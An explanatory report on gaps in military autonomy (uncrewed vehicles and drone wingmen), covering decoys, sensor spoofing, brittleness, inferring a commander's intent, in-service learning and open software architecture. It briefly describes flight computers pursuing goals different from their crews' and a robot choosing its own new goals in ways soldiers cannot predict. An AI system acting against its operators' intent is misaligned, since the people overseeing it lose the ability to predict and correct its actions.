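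An enemy can create unfamiliar conditions on purpose. Suppose software that looks for missile launchers flags 95% of them in tests, along with 5% of trucks. In an area with ten launchers and 100 trucks, it would flag 9.5 launchers and five trucks on average, so about two in three flags would be right. If the enemy then set out 40 decoys and the software flagged 80% of them, that would add 32 false flags. Only about one flag in five would then be right, even though the software still handled launchers and trucks as well as it did in tests.

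A second detector helps here, as it did with the flooded roofs. If a radar matched the camera's error rates on real vehicles, mistook only 30% of the decoys for launchers and made its mistakes independently, nearly half of the flags that passed both checks would be correct. The 2012 task force found that uncrewed vehicles generally relied on one sensor for each function, and that developers seemed to ignore ways of combining sensors. It also criticised programmes for developing new sensors when better software could have got more information from existing ones.

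Software that combines data from several sensors has to determine which sensors are reliable. In 2012, researchers could isolate independent faults in systems they had modelled completely. Linked faults and deliberately false readings were much harder to handle. For example, a fake satellite-navigation signal can shift an aircraft's position on the map while every instrument appears to be working normally. Murphy and Shields noted that uncrewed vehicles had so far worked in relatively benign conditions, so combat had not exposed much of this weakness.

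The 2025 and 2026 flights hardly tested it either, because the new American jets fired at digital targets and a crewed fighter found the target for the MQ-28. According to Air Force Times, General Atomics said the MQ-20 used its own sensors to make decisions during a February 2026 flight with an F-22, but the opponents were simulated.

Air combat software seems to be approaching harder cases. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* reports that AI-enabled systems routinely fly mock dogfights within visual range, and that combat beyond visual range is the next step. At that distance, the software's only information about its opponent comes from sensors and data links, which the opponent can jam or feed false signals. A convincing trial would include a "red team" that tries to fool the aircraft. The Board's 2016 study recommended red teams at every stage of development.

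### Brittleness outside the expected conditions

Brittle software works well in the conditions its designers expected and fails abruptly outside them. The 2012 task force traced much of this brittleness to wartime urgency. The services sent prototypes into combat, troops used them in ways nobody had planned, and units added staff to work around the limitations. The task force also linked greater autonomy to new kinds of failure, including deaths from friendly fire, citing a study of the Patriot missile system after the 2003 Iraq war.

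Some limits are easy to check. An aircraft that can fly safely in winds of up to 12 metres per second can measure the wind and turn back at 11. Limits that nobody wrote down are more dangerous. For example, a list of design conditions is unlikely to mention bales of damp hay, which heat up by themselves and, in the flood, might float past the camera as warm shapes the size of a crouching person.

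The Board's 2016 study called for machines that could recognise when they were outside their limits. One option was to run a model of the system during the mission and compare its predictions with events. If the model predicts that aircraft 2 will reach the mill in four minutes, but the aircraft has covered only a third of the distance after three, the model is wrong about something. The cause could be wind, a damaged propeller or a false position, and the software can request help without knowing which.

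Such a monitor also raises false alarms. Suppose it makes one comparison per aircraft each minute, and a harmless gust sets it off 1% of the time. Four aircraft on a 40-minute search make 160 comparisons, so the commander should expect one or two false alarms. Reducing false alarms would delay warnings, as it does when detecting a lost link. The monitor would also miss the hay, because the aircraft would be flying as predicted while its camera software misread the river.

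A vehicle that detects a problem could follow a fixed rule, such as stopping to wait for instructions. Bornstein described a more ambitious Army project, a ground robot for infantry squads that could choose a new goal when it met an unanticipated situation. This might make the robot less likely to fail in such situations, but soldiers would find it harder to predict. The project also tested ways of showing soldiers the robot's intentions and reasons.

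The accounts of the new jets' flights mostly describe tasks the testers had planned, so they can't show how the software copes with something unplanned. The failures that would be inserted to test pilots could also test the software, if its developers did not know about them beforehand.

### Recognising a teammate's state and intent

A good human teammate notices when a colleague is overloaded and understands why she wants something done. Software has to infer both from indirect signs.

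Suppose the flood commander is overloaded 20% of the time. She fails to answer within 20 seconds 60% of the time when she is overloaded and 10% of the time when she is not. Out of 100 questions, she would fail to answer 12 in time while overloaded and eight at other times. So when she doesn't answer in time, she is overloaded in only 60% of cases.

The software can improve its guess by also tracking missed radio calls. If the commander misses half of her calls when overloaded and one in 20 otherwise, a missed call and her silence together raise the chance of overload to about 94%. That calculation assumes the two signs are independent both when she is overloaded and when she isn't. The percentages would vary from person to person, and an exhausted commander may behave differently from a busy one.

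Researchers have made some progress on measuring workload, for example with the Munich helicopter assistant and the OFFSET swarm commanders. Bornstein reported early work on estimating a person's trust in software from behaviour and physiological signals. However, a person with a low workload can still have poor awareness, so software that measures only workload would sometimes help the wrong person.

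Intent is harder to infer because the same order can serve different purposes. Suppose the commander sends aircraft 3 to look at a weir. If she thinks people may be trapped there, the aircraft should search both banks. If she is worried that the weir will collapse, it should film the wall, and one clear picture may be enough. The Board's 2016 study expected significant benefits from machines that could infer a commander's intent and adapt to unforeseen situations. It also cited, as a warning, airliner crashes in the 1990s that happened because the crew and the flight computer had different goals, for example when the crew was trying to stay on the approach path while the computer was abandoning the landing.

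Bornstein's 2015 briefing listed awareness of a commander's intent as a far-term trend. The Munich planner had already inferred part of a pilot's plan by completing the tasks the pilot had entered, but it took the purpose from the mission order. Today a commander could state the purpose with each order, which would remove much of the guessing. However, she would have to update it whenever her reasons changed, which an overloaded person tends to forget.

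### Learning after fielding

Designers would like vehicles to learn in service, because no set of training examples covers everything a vehicle will encounter. In 2012 the task force noted that learning methods for navigation had worked in deserts without moving obstacles and on city streets with clear rules, but most uncrewed vehicles had to work in places that were both irregular and full of movement. Researchers could also train software by rewarding it for success, but this usually took far more attempts than a real robot could make.

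A vehicle that learns in the field can learn to miss people. Suppose its sensors flag 200 warm shapes on flat roofs, of which two are people and 198 are ventilation outlets that the sensor operators dismiss. Software that learns from those dismissals may stop flagging flat roofs altogether. The operators would then get fewer false alarms, but the software would miss the two people.

Four aircraft that learn separately will also come to behave differently. A team lead can no longer assume that aircraft 4 will react as aircraft 1 does, and test results from before the mission may no longer apply to any of them. The Board's 2016 study suggested giving people a record of what each system had learned, much like a human teammate's service history, and having people and machines rehearse missions together. Bornstein described a small study of licensing learning software on the basis of its training,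 as an organisation might license a human operator. The Pentagon planned no further studies on the subject.

Developers can avoid much of the difficulty by keeping the software fixed during a mission. The vehicles record what they encounter, engineers retrain the software on the ground, and testers check the new version before it goes to every vehicle. Shield AI hopes to update the new jets overnight, which would fit this arrangement but leave testers only a few hours to check each version. Overnight updates also would not help an aircraft that encountered a new kind of decoy during a mission. Learning between missions therefore looks achievable, but the published flights provide no evidence about vehicles that learn during one.

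### Separating the software from the aircraft

In 2012 the government often had to return to the original contractor to upgrade an uncrewed vehicle, because it did not own the software. The Board advised the services to acquire autonomy software separately from vehicles, own its source code and publish its interfaces, so that any company, laboratory or agency could improve it. The Board also asked each service to start at least one such project, preferably on an existing vehicle.

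The US Air Force's Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, or A-GRA, is the main test of this idea. *Air Force Integrates A-GRA Across Multiple CCA Platforms* (Edwards, 2026) describes it as a government-owned framework for a common standard in mission autonomy. In this kind of arrangement, the manufacturer's flight-control software keeps the aircraft stable, while separate mission software decides where it goes and what it does there. The standard specifies the messages between them, such as reports of the aircraft's position and fuel or requests for a new heading.

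A common standard matters more as the number of products grows. Five software packages and six types of aircraft could need 30 separate connections, but only 11 if each package and aircraft type connects to the standard.

*Air Force picks five firms to build autonomy package for drone wingmen* (Albon, 2024) reported that the Air Force had chosen software developers for the Collaborative Combat Aircraft. In February 2026 the Air Force announced that outside software now worked with both prototypes. The YFQ-42A used Collins Aerospace's software to follow an operator's commands from the ground for more than four hours (Air Force Times, *US Air Force's CCA program advances with auto-flying software integration*, 2026).

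Accounts differ on whether Shield AI's software had already flown on the YFQ-44A. Edwards reports that Collins and Shield AI had begun flight tests on the two jets, but Anduril, which builds the YFQ-44A, said at the time that it looked forward to flying Shield AI's software "very soon". Anduril is more likely to be right about its own aircraft.

The February announcement showed that outside companies could connect their software to these jets, but each company's software was still paired with one type of aircraft. Later flights provided better evidence. A YFQ-44A switched between Anduril's and Shield AI's software mid-flight, and Shield AI says its software carried out the F-22 pilot's directives in October.

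The Air Force has also built the separation into its purchasing. It awarded contracts for aircraft and software in June (Singsit, 2026, *US DAF awards contracts for Collaborative Combat Aircraft and software*) and published its open architecture standards in July (Smith, 2026, *Air Force Publishes Open Architecture Standards for Mission Systems, Autonomy*). European programmes are also working to integrate autonomy software into their prototypes, according to Shephard's *AI mission-autonomy software integration and partnerships see progress across CCA efforts*.

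Ownership of the programs is less clear than the Board wanted. Air Force Times calls them government-owned but also describes them as third-party software. The Air Force owns the architecture, but it may not own the programs that connect to it. If the companies own them, the Air Force can replace a supplier but may be unable to let another company repair or extend that supplier's code.

Two aircraft with a common interface can also fly differently. In a level turn at 250 metres per second, a jet that can pull 3 g needs a radius of about 2.3 kilometres, while one limited to 2 g needs about 3.7. Software that assumed the tighter turn could send the less agile jet into airspace it should avoid. Testers therefore still have to check each package on each aircraft. With five packages and six aircraft types, engineers would build only 11 connections, but testers would have to fly 30 combinations.

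### Does the shortfall lie in technology at all?

In 2012 the Board put much of the blame on poor design, weak coordination of research between the services, and the rush to deploy vehicles before anyone had worked out how to use them or train for them. In 2016 it judged changes across the department to be "of far greater importance—and urgency" than any single programme.

Some of the 2012 task force's best evidence came from the Predator. As the aircraft collected more data, the number of analysts needed to sort through it rose by 30%, yet only 5% of the data reached soldiers on foot. The task force also estimated that automatic takeoff and landing, which it considered proven technology, could save 30% of the Predator's operating costs.

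The task force also criticised the argument that one operator can safely handle many uncrewed vehicles because one air traffic controller can handle many aircraft. Each airliner has a pilot aboard to deal with an emergency, but an uncrewed-vehicle operator has to do both jobs and may have to switch suddenly from watching dots on a screen to flying a damaged aircraft. Better autopilots alone would not fix a staffing plan based on this comparison.

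The two gaps that have closed also support the Board's view, since closing them does not seem to have required a new kind of algorithm. The Air Force's 2023 procedures added automatic takeoff and landing to the MQ-9's normal operations 11 years after the Board called the capability proven. Separating software from the new jets depended mainly on a common standard and on contracts that let several companies compete.

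But organisation explains less about the gaps in perception, brittleness, intent and learning. A better contract would not make a detector harder to fool with decoys, and the Board asked for more research on perception and learning. Research on interaction between people and machines was relatively well funded, at about half of the Pentagon's 2015 autonomy budget, but much of it may not have reached the companies building the vehicles.

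The word "proven" also needs scrutiny, because *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* cites a review of 76 studies of people working with autonomous software, most of which took place in laboratories and had limited relevance to real use. Some of the services' apparent reluctance may therefore have been reasonable caution. The 2012 task force's example of Microsoft's Kinect, a games controller that tracks players with a camera, supports both views. Its methods had been in the scientific literature for decades, but Microsoft still had to spend heavily to make them work reliably in a product.

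Design can also reduce the harm from a technical gap before anyone closes it. Even if a detector can't recognise a decoy, its display can show the operator which sensors give conflicting readings of it.
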